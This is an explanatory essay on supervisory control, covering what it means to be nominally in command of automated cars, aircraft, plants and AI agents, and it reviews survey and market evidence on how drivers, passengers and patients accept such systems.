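# User acceptance of automated systems that keep a human nominally in command

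## What it means to be in command without operating

Many automated systems leave a person formally responsible for the result even though that person is not operating them. A clinician signs off on an algorithm's reading, an engineer approves the commands of an AI agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools), or a driver sits at the wheel of a car that mostly steers itself. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call this supervisory control and call the person the supervisor. Whether people accept such systems, and whether they should, depends a good deal on what the supervisor's role is in practice.

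Suppose a commuter on a motorway switches on a system that steers and keeps its distance from the car ahead. For forty minutes he does little except rest his hands on the wheel and glance at the mirrors out of habit, and he barely notices the cars he passes. He is still the driver. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which defines the numbered levels of driving automation, assigns roles according to the system's design, regardless of what people actually do. In its example, a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control keeps the role even while neglecting it. The commuter also remains legally responsible, although he takes a less active part in control, a tension that George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) set out to study in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*.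 Now suppose the car heads for a motorcycle that its cameras have missed. In what sense was he in command until this moment, and is he in command now?

### Authority, control and responsibility

Authority is the recognised power to intervene. The driver of a partly automated car may brake, steer or switch the system off, and the system has to give way. Control is actual influence over what the car does from minute to minute. Responsibility means answering for the outcome. The driver of an ordinary car has all three, while a passenger on a train has hardly any. Partial automation takes over much of the control but leaves the authority and the responsibility with the driver.

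A supervisor has effective command when they have authority, information, ability and time. Information means that they know, or can find out at a glance, what the system is doing and what it is about to encounter. Ability includes both skill and current condition, since an excellent driver who has fallen asleep has none. Time is the interval between when the supervisor could first notice a problem and when nothing they do will help. A supervisor who has authority but lacks any of the other three is only nominally in command. Having more of one does not make up for lacking another. A driver with twenty years of experience can do little in half a second, and extra time does not help a clinician who cannot see the scan.

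Whether command is effective or nominal can also depend on the type of failure. On the same stretch of road and with the same system, our commuter may have effective command over a slow drift towards the verge but only nominal command over a sudden swerve.

The law has a similar test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) point out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, whereas some kinds of civil liability require only a simpler causal link. They warn that holding people responsible without the relevant kind of control may be unfair and hard to enforce in court. Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

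### What the SAE levels ask of the person

SAE's scale runs from 0 to 5. The three grades in the middle matter most here, and they are easiest to tell apart by the person's duties.

| Level | What the system does | What the person must do | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Steers and controls speed, but recognises only some hazards | Watch constantly and intervene at once when needed | The car may carry on into a hazard it has not recognised |
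| 3 | Does all the driving within set conditions | Respond when asked, and react to an obvious failure of the vehicle | Some systems can stop the car, but the design relies on the person |
| 4 | Does all the driving within set conditions and handles its own failures | Nothing, as long as those conditions hold | The car brings itself to a stable stop |

Level 3 differs from Level 2 in that the user no longer has to monitor the road, but only to maintain what SAE International calls receptivity. A person can hear a fire alarm without watching it, and a Level 3 user can likewise look away from the road, but he must be able to notice a takeover request, the system's demand that he resume control. He should also react to a burst tyre, which he will feel as the car pulls to one side, but he isn't expected to notice that the glass has fallen out of a door mirror.

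At Level 4 of SAE's driving automation scale, the user has fewer duties and may sleep, but he also has less authority. Level 2 and 3 systems disengage immediately when the user wants them to, while a Level 4 system may delay. A user who cannot count on regaining control at once is a passenger, which is also SAE's term for him.

An SAE level describes a feature in use, and one car may offer several features at different levels. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the feature to do, and according to SAE, nobody can derive it from observation alone. The level therefore doesn't establish whether a driver has effective command. Level 3, by definition, includes a request to take over that comes early enough for an appropriate response, but experiments are needed to test whether real drivers can respond well in the time they get.

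Supervision also takes different forms outside cars, and these fail in different ways. A Level 2 driver and an operator in a chemical plant's control room both watch a continuous process, and they often have to notice trouble without an alert. Other supervisors stand by for a request to intervene, so the system has to detect the trouble. They can do something else meanwhile, but their command depends on whether the request comes and how much warning it gives. Where a supervisor approves single decisions, the system pauses at chosen points until he says yes or no. The pause draws his attention briefly and often gives him plenty of time, but he may be unable to tell a good proposal from a bad one. He is then close to a case that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take from the debate on weapons, the operator who is "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on".

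### From undersea arms to Bainbridge's ironies

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) was an early and influential treatment of supervisory control. It reviewed how people on the surface could search for, recover and handle objects through remote vehicles with mechanical arms. Divers were near the limits of safe depth, and nobody could yet build a robot that would do such varied work alone, so supervisory control was the compromise. The operator gives a computer a set of instructions, which it carries out for a short period under restricted conditions while the operator watches, ready to take the controls or change the plan. To have the arm take a nut off a bolt, for example, the operator would enter the steps and then watch the arm carry them out.

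That operator is busy planning, instructing and checking, with little time between tasks. The commuter has the same formal position but almost none of the work. Much of the difficulty since then has come from letting the machine run for longer before the human has to do anything.

By 1983, people in many fields were supervising automated systems instead of operating them directly. In *Supervisory Control Systems*, Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues (1983) found this arrangement in chemical and nuclear plants, aircraft, ships, urban rapid transit and the monitoring of hospital patients. In these jobs, a single decision could have very serious consequences, and the operator had to take in a lot of information quickly.

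*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), published the same year, is the classic account of what goes wrong in such jobs. It deals mainly with process plants, with examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge starts with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not think how to automate, an arbitrary collection that nobody planned as a job. The operator's main tasks are to check that the automatic system is working and to take over when it is not.

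Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. After a long time spent only monitoring, an experienced operator may control the process like a beginner. When he takes over, he cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from his own clumsy correction. He also needs more skill than usual, because something has probably gone wrong with the process. And he knows too little about its current state. Operators who ran plants by hand might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who has to act quickly has no time to do this.

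Checking that the automation is working is no easier. Bainbridge, citing earlier experiments on vigilance, says that even a highly motivated person can maintain effective visual attention for only about half an hour when very little happens. The plant therefore needs alarms, and someone then has to notice when an alarm has failed. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not solve the attention problem, because people can write numbers down without noticing what they are.

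Bainbridge argues that an operator who monitors a computer's decisions has an impossible task. The plant uses the computer because it decides faster than he does and takes more into account, so he cannot verify its decisions as it makes them. He can only judge whether they seem acceptable, and if human judgement was not good enough for the job in the first place, it is unclear what standard he should apply. She ends by suggesting that the most successful systems, where a person rarely has to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

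Bainbridge's argument draws on other people's studies rather than a new experiment, and parts of it need care when applied outside the control room. A motorway is full of events, for example, so the half-hour limit does not transfer directly to driving. The general pattern transfers better. Supervisors lose ability through lack of practice, have less information because they are removed from the process, and have no time to respond to a sudden failure, yet they keep the same authority. Bainbridge also knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. This is a single anecdote, but those operators had a working automatic system and evidently did not want the role that came with it.

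### Tracking and tracing

A separate literature on autonomous weapons addresses the same problem. Campaigners and diplomats who feared machines that would select and attack targets on their own called for "meaningful human control", and the phrase won wide support before anyone had said precisely what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two necessary conditions for such control.

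Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them, so its behaviour would have been different if those reasons or facts had been different. Good results do not prove that a system meets this condition. One image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies very well, but it relied on the snow in the background of the wolf pictures and would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

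The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold that person to account for its effects. It extends a familiar judgement about drunk drivers, who may be unable to control the car when it crashes but are still responsible because they decided to drink. A system can fail this condition even when everyone acts in good faith. For example, the programmers of a weapon may know its limits but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overrate the weapon. No single person then understands both the weapon and their own responsibility for its effects.

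Meaningful human control is a property of the whole arrangement of machine, designers, rules and users, while effective command belongs to one person at one moment, so one can exist without the other. A system may track the reasons of a legislator or an engineer, so a Level 4 car could in principle satisfy both conditions while its passenger sleeps. On this account, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack also has meaningful control of it, so the two philosophers do not offer such control as a guarantee of good conduct. They leave open how responsive a system must be, and to whose reasons, in a given setting, so people who agree on the definition can still disagree about a particular car.

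### Four supervisors

The commuter with a Level 2 system has authority and, after years of driving, presumably the skill. But he has the information he needs only while he watches the road, and the system may not warn him of a hazard it has failed to recognise. He is therefore in command only while he pays attention, and complacency (reduced checking of a process that usually works) tends to reduce that attention.

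A driver's authority over an automated car is partly physical. In a simulator study by George and colleagues, 24 drivers overtook slower traffic on a country road, and in every automated run the steering automation headed for a motorcycle without warning. In one mode, the driver and the automation both applied force to the wheel throughout. In the other, the automation let go once the driver pushed hard enough. The more the two forces conflicted, the less the drivers felt that the car understood them, and drivers named resistance in the wheel as one of the things that weakened their sense of control. But each run lasted under two minutes and the researchers had told the drivers to expect failures, so the study shows people at their most alert. The participants were also young and from one university community, and the researchers treat the results as preliminary.

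Level 3 automation is designed to let a driver read while the car drives itself, which leaves him with authority but very little information. While he reads, his command is nominal. It can become effective after a takeover request if he puts the book down, works out what is happening and acts in time. This depends on the system detecting when it has reached its limits. If it misses an obstacle and issues no request, he is in a worse position to respond than a driver who is required to watch the road.

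The airline pilot in cruise comes closest to effective command. Bainbridge contrasts aircraft with nuclear reactors, where some failures unfold within seconds. Slower failures leave time for well-practised responses, but these require frequent training on a realistic simulator, and private motorists get no comparable training. The pilot's information is less reliable, because an automatic controller can mask a developing fault by correcting for it until it no longer can.

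The pilot's command is also sometimes nominal by design. When two aircraft come dangerously close, the normal policy is for him to defer to the collision avoidance system, although he can override it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven place his responsibility in the duty to check beforehand that the cockpit will let him do what he ought to do. He relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics even for this check, and if one of them has failed to do his part, that person may be responsible instead.

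An engineer who approves an AI agent's commands is effectively in command only of the steps whose consequences he can work out for himself. The agent does nothing until he answers, so he has authority and, unless his workload presses him, time, but he may still be unable to judge what he is approving. *AI and the ironies of automation*, an essay by a software practitioner, applies Bainbridge's argument to agents that do office work under a human monitor, and her point about judgement also fits the engineer. She wrote that if a person is to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to reach them by methods and at a pace that he can follow, even where that is not the most efficient way. An agent that works through a large body of code faster than its supervisor can read does not meet that condition. The engineer sees the next command, perhaps with a line of explanation, and has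 to guess at the plan it belongs to. Approving commands one by one is also a poor way to catch those that are harmless alone but do damage in sequence. He uses the same keystroke to approve a command that deletes one named file, which he can judge, and a script that changes access rights across a company's servers, which may be beyond him.

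## Why people accept systems they must supervise

Acceptance means willingness to use a system or to be exposed to it. Researchers measure it in at least four ways, which can give different results for the same person. For example, a count of installations would have included Bainbridge's night-shift operators as users of automation, even though they switched it off when they could.

Attitude is how favourably someone regards the system, and intention is what they say they will do with it. Purchase is whether they pay for it, and continued use is whether they still switch it on after the novelty wears off. A driver may like the idea of a car that handles traffic jams, say they will use one, and then refuse to pay for the option. Another may get the same feature in a package with heated seats, try it twice and leave it off. Surveys can ask thousands of people who have never sat in the car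 about their attitudes and intentions, but only people who have the car can show continued use.

### How the acceptance models work

Much of the survey research borrows its models from the study of information systems. The Technology Acceptance Model (TAM) explains the uptake of a technology mainly by how useful and how easy to use people think it is. The extended Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT2) keeps both factors and adds others, including enjoyment, social influence (how much the people around a user support using the technology), and the knowledge and help available to the user. These factors predict the intention to use a technology, which in turn predicts use. A survey taken at one moment can test only the link between the factors and intention.

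Respondents rate their agreement with a list of statements. The researchers group the statements into factors and estimate a path coefficient for each one, which measures how strongly it is associated with intention to use the car when the other factors are held fixed. For example, if the coefficient for expected usefulness is 0.36, the model predicts that two drivers who differ by one standard deviation in how useful they expect the car to be, but match on every other factor, will differ by 0.36 of a standard deviation in intention.

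Neither model accounts for supervision. Both treat the technology as a tool, but a Level 3 car also requires its user to be ready to take over. In *User Acceptance of AI in Transport*, Nordhoff, Calvert and colleagues (2026) therefore added two factors to UTAUT2, trust and "teaming", which is their word for a driver's readiness to work with the car.

### What 9,339 drivers expected of Level 3

The survey ran online in February 2021, with about a thousand drivers in each of nine countries: Brazil, China, France, Germany, Hungary, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. None had experience with the system. They read that the car could drive itself on motorways, in towns and when parking, that they could do anything except sleep while it drove, and that it might ask them to take over at any time.

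Respondents were more likely to say they would use a Level 3 car eventually than to say they would buy one next. 46% agreed that they intended to use one "in the future", and 27% disagreed. Only 31% agreed that the next car they bought would be a Level 3 car, and about 40% disagreed. Similarly, 39% disagreed that they planned to use one once it became available. More than a quarter of respondents were neutral on each statement.

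The factor names can be misleading, because Nordhoff and colleagues dropped statements that fitted poorly with the rest. The table lists the statements they kept.

| Factor | Statements left in the model | Path coefficient to intention |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | The car would get me there more safely; more comfortably | 0.36 |
| Social influence | It would give me status and prestige; I would be proud to own one | 0.30 |
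| Trust | I would be suspicious of it; I would feel hesitant about using it (both reversed) | 0.25 |
| Enjoyment | Using it would be enjoyable | 0.06 |
| Support | I could acquire the knowledge to use it | 0.03 |
| Teaming | I would not want to monitor it; I would not want to stop what I am doing to take over (both reversed) | −0.08 |

Social influence here mostly means pride and prestige, because the statement about what valued friends would prefer was dropped. The statement "I would trust conditionally automated cars" was also dropped, so trust here means the absence of suspicion and hesitation. People who feel hesitant about using a car are unlikely to say they plan to use it, so part of the 0.25 association between trust and intention may arise because the trust measure partly captures intention.

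The ranking is also less firm than the size of the sample suggests. Enjoyment was the strongest predictor in an earlier survey by some of the same researchers. In this one it has almost no effect in the model, although by itself it correlates with intention as strongly as usefulness does (0.72 in both cases). People who expected the car to be useful also expected to enjoy it, and the model assigns nearly all of the combined effect to usefulness.

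Social influence also predicts intention indirectly, through usefulness (0.66) and trust (0.67). Multiplying the coefficients along each route and adding the results gives a total effect on intention of about 0.79 for social influence and 0.41 for usefulness. That would make pride a much stronger predictor than comfort and safety. But the researchers assumed the direction of each effect in advance and collected all the answers in one sitting. Drivers who already want the car may call it useful and imagine being proud of it because they want it.

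Some 71% wanted to stay engaged in the driving, for instance by occasionally touching the wheel, so that they could respond to a request. Two-thirds accepted that they might have to take over after a long time with their eyes off the road, and 59% wanted the car to monitor whether they were able to. The teaming factor includes none of these three statements. It consists of the two negative statements in the table, and its internal consistency (0.66) is below the usual threshold of 0.70. The public seems less ready to supervise when judged by its answers to those two. Almost half rejected the idea of not monitoring the car, but a quarter agreed with it, as Level 3 allows. The 23% who would not want to stop what they were doing when the car asked them to take over are more worrying, because stopping is the one thing Level 3 requires of them.

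Drivers who were readier to cooperate had a slightly weaker intention to use the car. The researchers found this counterintuitive and suspected their measure of cooperation, which they had had to create themselves. A plausible explanation is that Level 3 frees drivers from watching the road, and a driver who is happy to watch gains little from that. The negative coefficient may also come from the questionnaire's wording. People who tend to agree with any statement would agree both that they intend to use the car and that they would not want to monitor it, which could be enough to produce the result. The coefficient is only −0.08, so the finding is weak evidence whichever explanation is right.

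Surveys of people who have never used a system have limits that a larger sample cannot fix. Respondents were imagining a car, with no price attached, that could handle city streets as well as motorways, which is far more than the Level 3 cars later sold in Germany could do. They all had internet access, which the researchers think may have inflated acceptance. A person's stated wish to stay engaged is also not evidence of what they will be doing after forty uneventful minutes.

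### After the first drive

Experience can change these answers quickly. In *Acceptance and Trust*, Schwindt-Drews, Storms and colleagues (2023) put 30 people with no experience of Level 3 into a Mercedes EQS with Drive Pilot, the first series-production Level 3 system approved for German roads. The participants watched a two-minute film about the system, then drove in commuter traffic on a motorway near Darmstadt. Drive Pilot worked only up to 60 km/h, outside roadworks and behind another vehicle. Each participant used it about five times, for a little over three minutes on average. They filled in the same questionnaires before and after the drive.

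On a seven-point scale, trust rose from 4.84 to 6.12, and expected usefulness showed the clearest gain of all the acceptance measures. Intention to use the car rose less, from 5.60 to 6.03. That change was barely significant (p = 0.048) and would not be significant after a strict correction for testing nine acceptance scales. Perceived safety and anxiety did not change significantly. Participants were already willing to use the car before the drive, so the drive mainly convinced them that the system was useful and that they could operate it.

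In interviews afterwards, 28 of the 30 participants called the system practical or comfortable. But nine had felt unable to turn their attention away from the driving because they thought they had to monitor the car, and four said that using it was as strenuous as driving. These people were supervising a Level 3 car as if it were Level 2, though most expected this to pass with practice. Participants also found the low speed and the early shut-off before roadworks too restrictive for regular use, which a questionnaire about a hypothetical car would not have revealed.

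The study has no comparison group, and a supervisor filmed the participants as they drove. The participants came from a university's volunteer pool and liked technology more than most people do. Some of the rise may be due to spending a pleasant half-hour in an expensive car. There were also early signs that people can accept a system without using it properly. Two participants tried to change their seating position while the car drove, which could have slowed a takeover. Later, when only the Level 2 system was on, some let go of the wheel and the car had to warn them. The questionnaires did not measure calibration, which is how well the participants' new trust matched what the system could do.

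Owners of Level 2 systems have had much longer to form an opinion, but good figures on how much they use them are scarce. General Motors (GM) sells Super Cruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped roads while a camera checks that they are watching. In October 2025 GM said customers had driven 700 million miles with it, according to *Cadillac Will Have You Watching Movies Behind the Wheel by 2028* (Hurd, 2025). A year later the figure had passed 1.2 billion, the Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức reported in *GM sắp có công nghệ chạy ôtô cao tốc*. This growth suggests that the people who use the system like it, though the total also rises with every car sold. It doesn't show what share of their driving owners hand over, or how many never switch the system on.

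The 95% figure in TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) is one man's estimate of his own reliance on Tesla's supervised Full Self-Driving, also a Level 2 system. He drives full-time for Uber, so he spends far more hours in traffic than an ordinary owner, and he told a newspaper that the car was "designed to change your life". His case shows that a person can keep handing over nearly all the driving while legally responsible for every mile, but it does not establish how common this is.

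### A little room to adjust

People may accept supervised systems partly because they can interfere with them. The best-known evidence comes from a study of forecasting, *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which found that people are especially reluctant to use a statistical algorithm once they have seen it perform, even if they have seen it beat a human forecaster. They lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. This may be one reason the Darmstadt drivers were so content afterwards. They had experienced refusals and unexplained shut-offs, but nothing in the researchers' account suggests that they had seen the car make a dangerous error.

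The same three researchers then tested a remedy in the three studies of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016). Participants made forecasts with money at stake, choosing between their own judgement and an imperfect algorithm built by experts. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm when they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. The preference held in all three studies even when the experimenters severely restricted the changes participants could make.

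The gain in performance is unsurprising if the algorithm forecasts better than the person, because getting him to use it helps and tightly limiting his changes limits the harm they can do. It is odd that so little freedom was enough to persuade people to use the algorithm.

Other evidence suggests that people do not dislike algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, argue that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement, and note that people already rely widely on spell-checkers, search engines and film recommendations. The two findings are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest, because much of the algorithmic advice that people readily take leaves the final decision to them. A writer can reject any correction a spell-checker offers, and a viewer can ignore Netflix's top recommendation.

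Tesla owners can choose among five driving profiles, from "sloth" to "Mad Max", which change how assertively the car behaves but leave the driver responsible. The forecasting results suggest that this kind of token control might make owners more willing to hand over the driving, but those results come from a much less demanding setting. A forecaster sees the number he is about to change, has time to think, risks only a little money and may leave the forecast alone. A Level 2 driver has a duty to intervene, at speed, and there is no cap on the size of his mistake. The 71% who wanted to stay engaged in driving may have wanted the option to intervene, as the forecaster has, rather than a duty to watch all the time.

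The result also suggests that acceptance is not a reliable sign of good design. In these experiments, even a severely limited power to intervene was enough to increase use, so supervisors may be content with nominal command. A slider or a confirm button can make them feel involved in the outcome without giving them any more information, ability or time.

### What buyers would pay for

Level 3 has also been tested on the market, where buyers have to pay for it. Honda was first, with limited approval in Japan for its Sensing Elite system. Mercedes-Benz met the international requirements in December 2021 and began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in May 2022, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*. BMW followed in March 2024 with Personal Pilot L3 in the 7 Series. By the end of 2026, both German companies had released updated flagships without Level 3.

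The Level 3 system that BMW's customers were turning down let drivers watch a film in a traffic jam. It worked only up to 60 km/h, and not in roadworks, rain or temperatures below 3°C, according to BMWBLOG's *BMW Explains Why It's Dropping Level 3 Self-Driving Tech* (2026). The same article gives the German price as €5,110, while heise online's *Autonomous Driving* puts it at €6,000. Joachim Post, BMW's head of development, said in March 2026 that demand was too low for the company to make a profit. The replacement is a Level 2 system that costs €1,450 in the iX3, BMW's new electric SUV. It allows hands-free driving and stops at red lights, but the driver has to keep watching. In November, Padeanu (2026), in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*, reported that BMW still cited weak demand but was continuing to develop Level 3.

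Mercedes first attributed its pause of Level 3 driving to lukewarm demand and high production costs. Drive Pilot had by then reached 95 km/h in Germany, but its old computer lacked the power for even 5 km/h more, according to auto motor und sport's *Keine Level-3-Autonomie mehr*. In the United States, the system ran only on certain motorways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph. Drivers there paid for the hardware and then $2,500 a year, according to TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. The company's technology chief, Jörg Burzer, conceded in late 2026 that Mercedes had been too early and had needed to learn what customers really wanted.

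Mercedes said early in 2026 that it was working on a Level 3 version for speeds up to 130 km/h, and its head of driver assistance repeated in June that the company was not giving up Level 3, though nobody has named a date. Motor1's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* reports instead that the company will skip Level 3 and aim for Level 4 some time after 2030. Auto.cz disputes this, and Mercedes's statements better support its account.

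Other carmakers are divided over Level 3. Stellantis shelved its programme in 2025 because of cost, the difficulty of validation and limited consumer interest, according to S&P Global (2026). GM is going ahead with an "eyes-off" Super Cruise for motorways, planned for the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ. EcoloAuto reported in *General Motors commencera à tester sa technologie d'aide à la conduite* that GM had announced tests on public roads with 200 cars, each with a test driver. S&P Global also lists Chinese carmakers among those that have publicly confirmed plans for Level 3, though carmakers do not always carry out such plans.

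Buyers in Germany were judging a whole package, and the parts they could most easily object to were the price and the narrow conditions of use. The German withdrawals are therefore not good evidence that drivers refused to pay for a car that may require them to take over at any moment. Carmakers also had their own reasons to withdraw, including the sensors, the slow pace of national approval and, at Level 3, the prospect of liability for crashes. Post's remark concerned profit, so a fair number of people may have wanted the system at a price that BMW could not offer. The record does fit the survey's result for usefulness, and the Darmstadt drivers had complained of the same narrow conditions after a single trip.

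Level 2 systems are spreading, and S&P Global expects the advanced, often hands-free versions to grow much faster than Level 3 up to 2030 because they work on more roads, need less hardware and leave responsibility with the driver. The two differ so much in price and in where they work that sales cannot show which form of supervision people prefer. Whatever their motive, buyers who choose the cheaper and more versatile Level 2 system take on the duty to watch the road constantly, and in a hands-free car they have even less to do while watching.

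## Why passengers, patients and the public want a human in command

A driver who buys a hands-free Level 2 system has to supervise it, but passengers in a self-driving bus and patients whose scans an algorithm reads before a doctor does are exposed to automation without having to supervise it. If someone else supervises it for them, they get the reassurance without doing the work, and they pay for it at most through the fare or the hospital bill. They therefore have good reason to ask for a supervisor and little reason to ask whether that person can do the job. Someone who finds it tiresome to watch his own car may still insist on a pilot in the cockpit.

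### Self-driving cars with and without an operator

In September 2019, interviewers for the European Commission's Eurobarometer 92.1 survey visited 27,565 people at home in 28 countries. They asked how comfortable each person would be travelling in a fully automated vehicle with a human operator on board, with an operator supervising remotely, and with no human supervision. Kaszas and Roberts (2023) reanalysed the answers in *Comfort with varying levels of human supervision in self-driving cars*.

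| Answer | Operator on board | Remote operator | No operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totally comfortable | 33.5% | 10.4% | 6.6% |
| Fairly comfortable | 36.2% | 26.2% | 15.2% |
| Not very comfortable | 14.4% | 31.6% | 26.3% |
| Not at all comfortable | 13.3% | 29.0% | 48.6% |
| Don't know or no answer | 2.6% | 2.9% | 3.3% |

About 70% of respondents were at least fairly comfortable with an automated vehicle that had an operator on board, 37% with one that had a remote operator, and 22% with one that had no operator. Moving the operator out of the vehicle lowered the share by 33 percentage points, and removing the operator altogether lowered it by only another 15. People evidently wanted more than a human in charge somewhere. An operator on board can reach a brake and will also be hurt if the vehicle crashes, but we cannot tell from the answers which of these mattered. The interviewers had also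 explained that such vehicles "will not require intervention of a human user". Taken literally, this leaves an operator little to do. Many respondents therefore either doubted it or wanted an operator there for some reason other than driving.

Kaszas and Roberts then estimated how each characteristic was related to comfort, holding the others fixed. Men were more comfortable than women, and the gap widened as supervision fell. Men's odds of choosing a higher comfort rating were 1.12 times women's with an operator on board, 1.39 times with a remote operator and 1.73 times with none. Younger and better-educated people were generally more comfortable. People who had heard about automated vehicles in the past year had 58% higher odds of choosing a higher rating with an operator on board, but there was no significant difference without one.

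Attitudes to personal data were among the best predictors of comfort. With an operator on board, people who disliked sharing data with private companies were about as comfortable as anyone else. With no operator, their odds of giving a higher comfort rating were 0.29 times those of people fully at ease with such sharing. Unease about sharing data with public authorities mattered most with an operator on board. Perhaps passengers alone in the car feel dependent on the company that runs it. The survey took all its measurements at once, so it cannot show what caused what.

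A minority became more comfortable as supervision decreased. Of these people, 24% were from Romania, Hungary and Poland, compared with 10.8% of the whole sample. Kaszas and Roberts suggest that people in some of these countries may trust each other less, but they did not test this. If they are right, a human in command reassures only those who expect that person to be competent and well-meaning.

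### One pilot, or none

Airline passengers are used to two pilots. In a 2017 survey of 8,000 people by the Swiss bank UBS, 54% said they were unwilling to fly in a plane with no pilot and 17% said they would happily do so, IBTimes UK reported. UBS estimated that pilotless planes could save $35 billion a year (Nusca, 2017, *1 in 2 People Say They Won’t Fly*).

Passengers seem to accept a single pilot more readily than none. Stewart and Harris (2019), in *Passenger Attitudes to Flying on a Single-Pilot Commercial Aircraft*, found that 45.9% of 117 people in a British online survey would take a short flight with one pilot. They also see attitudes to pilotless flight improving, because 10.5% of respondents accepted it in a 2003 survey and 34.8% in a 2015 survey. That trend may not be real, because the UBS figure for 2017 was only 17% and the surveys used different questions and samples.

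The Australian and International Pilots Association, which opposes single-pilot flights, published much less favourable figures from a poll of 1,022 Australian adults. Its press release *Passengers reject single-pilot flights*, also carried by Medianet (2023), reports that 89% would feel less safe with one pilot than with two or more, and 83% would be more hesitant to book. Only 21% had heard of the plans. The poll asked people to compare one pilot with two, while Stewart and Harris asked whether they would fly. A person can feel less safe and still board, especially if the ticket is cheap, as several people in the British study said.

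Stewart and Harris had first held focus groups with 18 people, who worried that a lone pilot might have a heart attack, tire on a long flight or make a mistake that nobody would catch. Every group brought up the Germanwings pilot who deliberately crashed his airliner in 2015. Participants wanted a second pilot partly as a check on the first, because they were afraid of what a pilot alone might do.

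The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) examined some of the same worries in a study of reduced crews, mainly on flights where one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other rests. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reported that in June 2025 the agency concluded that, with current cockpits, this could not be sufficiently shown to be as safe as having two pilots at work. The agency named five problem areas: detecting that a pilot is incapacitated, fatigue, sleep inertia (grogginess after waking), the loss of cross-checks, and physiological needs such as going to the toilet.

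In their study for the agency, *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) explain why a second pilot is hard to replace. A co-pilot can see a colleague sweat, change colour or enter an illogical command, and can ask what is wrong. In one simulation, co-pilots took an average of 90 seconds to detect incapacitation, and the researchers found no equipment that detected it as reliably. In one of their own simulator scenarios, a pilot flying alone made a mistake in choosing a diversion airport, and nobody corrected it until the resting pilot returned. A pilot who has just woken may also think less clearly for up to 35 minutes.

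None of this proves that flying with one pilot during the cruise is dangerous. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of some planned systems, and EASA may reconsider once new cockpit technology has proved its benefit with two pilots on board. But the agency's case for the second pilot is based on the work he does, regardless of how passengers feel about him. *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) lists regulators, pilots, airlines, air traffic controllers and manufacturers among the groups the project consulted, but not passengers, although the British focus groups had named several of the same problems.

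### Doctors who use AI

Patients tend to accept AI more readily when a doctor makes the final decision. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. The patients, who were not a random sample, generally supported AI in health care but preferred physicians to lead the decisions. *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust* (Chen and Cui, 2025) cites a study of skin cancer screening in which 94% of patients would accept AI as an assistant but only 41% would accept it on its own. *Exploring Primary Care Patients' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a review, cites a Dutch study in which 78% of women did not fully support AI reading mammograms without a radiologist.

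Having a doctor in charge does not remove distrust of AI. Chen and Cui showed each of 1,762 American adults one of four descriptions of the same doctor, chosen at random, and asked how likely they were to seek the doctor's help. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average was 0.63 when the description said that the doctor did not use AI and 0.50 when it did not mention AI. It fell to 0.34 for a doctor who used AI moderately and 0.30 for one who used it extensively. Participants may have suspected that a doctor who relies on AI no longer really makes the decision, but the experiment did not test this. The descriptions gave ChatGPT as the example and mentioned no benefit, so people might object less to a tested diagnostic tool.

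The focus groups in *Patients’ Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics* were much more favourable. All but three participants would have chosen a radiology practice that used AI to investigate a suspected serious illness such as multiple sclerosis. Their condition was that radiologists interpret the findings and remain responsible for the final diagnosis. One participant said the decision "must remain with the physician, without restriction".

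In *Patient acceptance of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, a small study of screening for eye damage from diabetes, most patients wanted AI only to double-check the ophthalmologist. This reverses the usual form of supervision, in which a doctor checks the machine. Doctors who examine the images themselves have information that doctors who sign off a machine's reading may lack.

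### What people may want from the human

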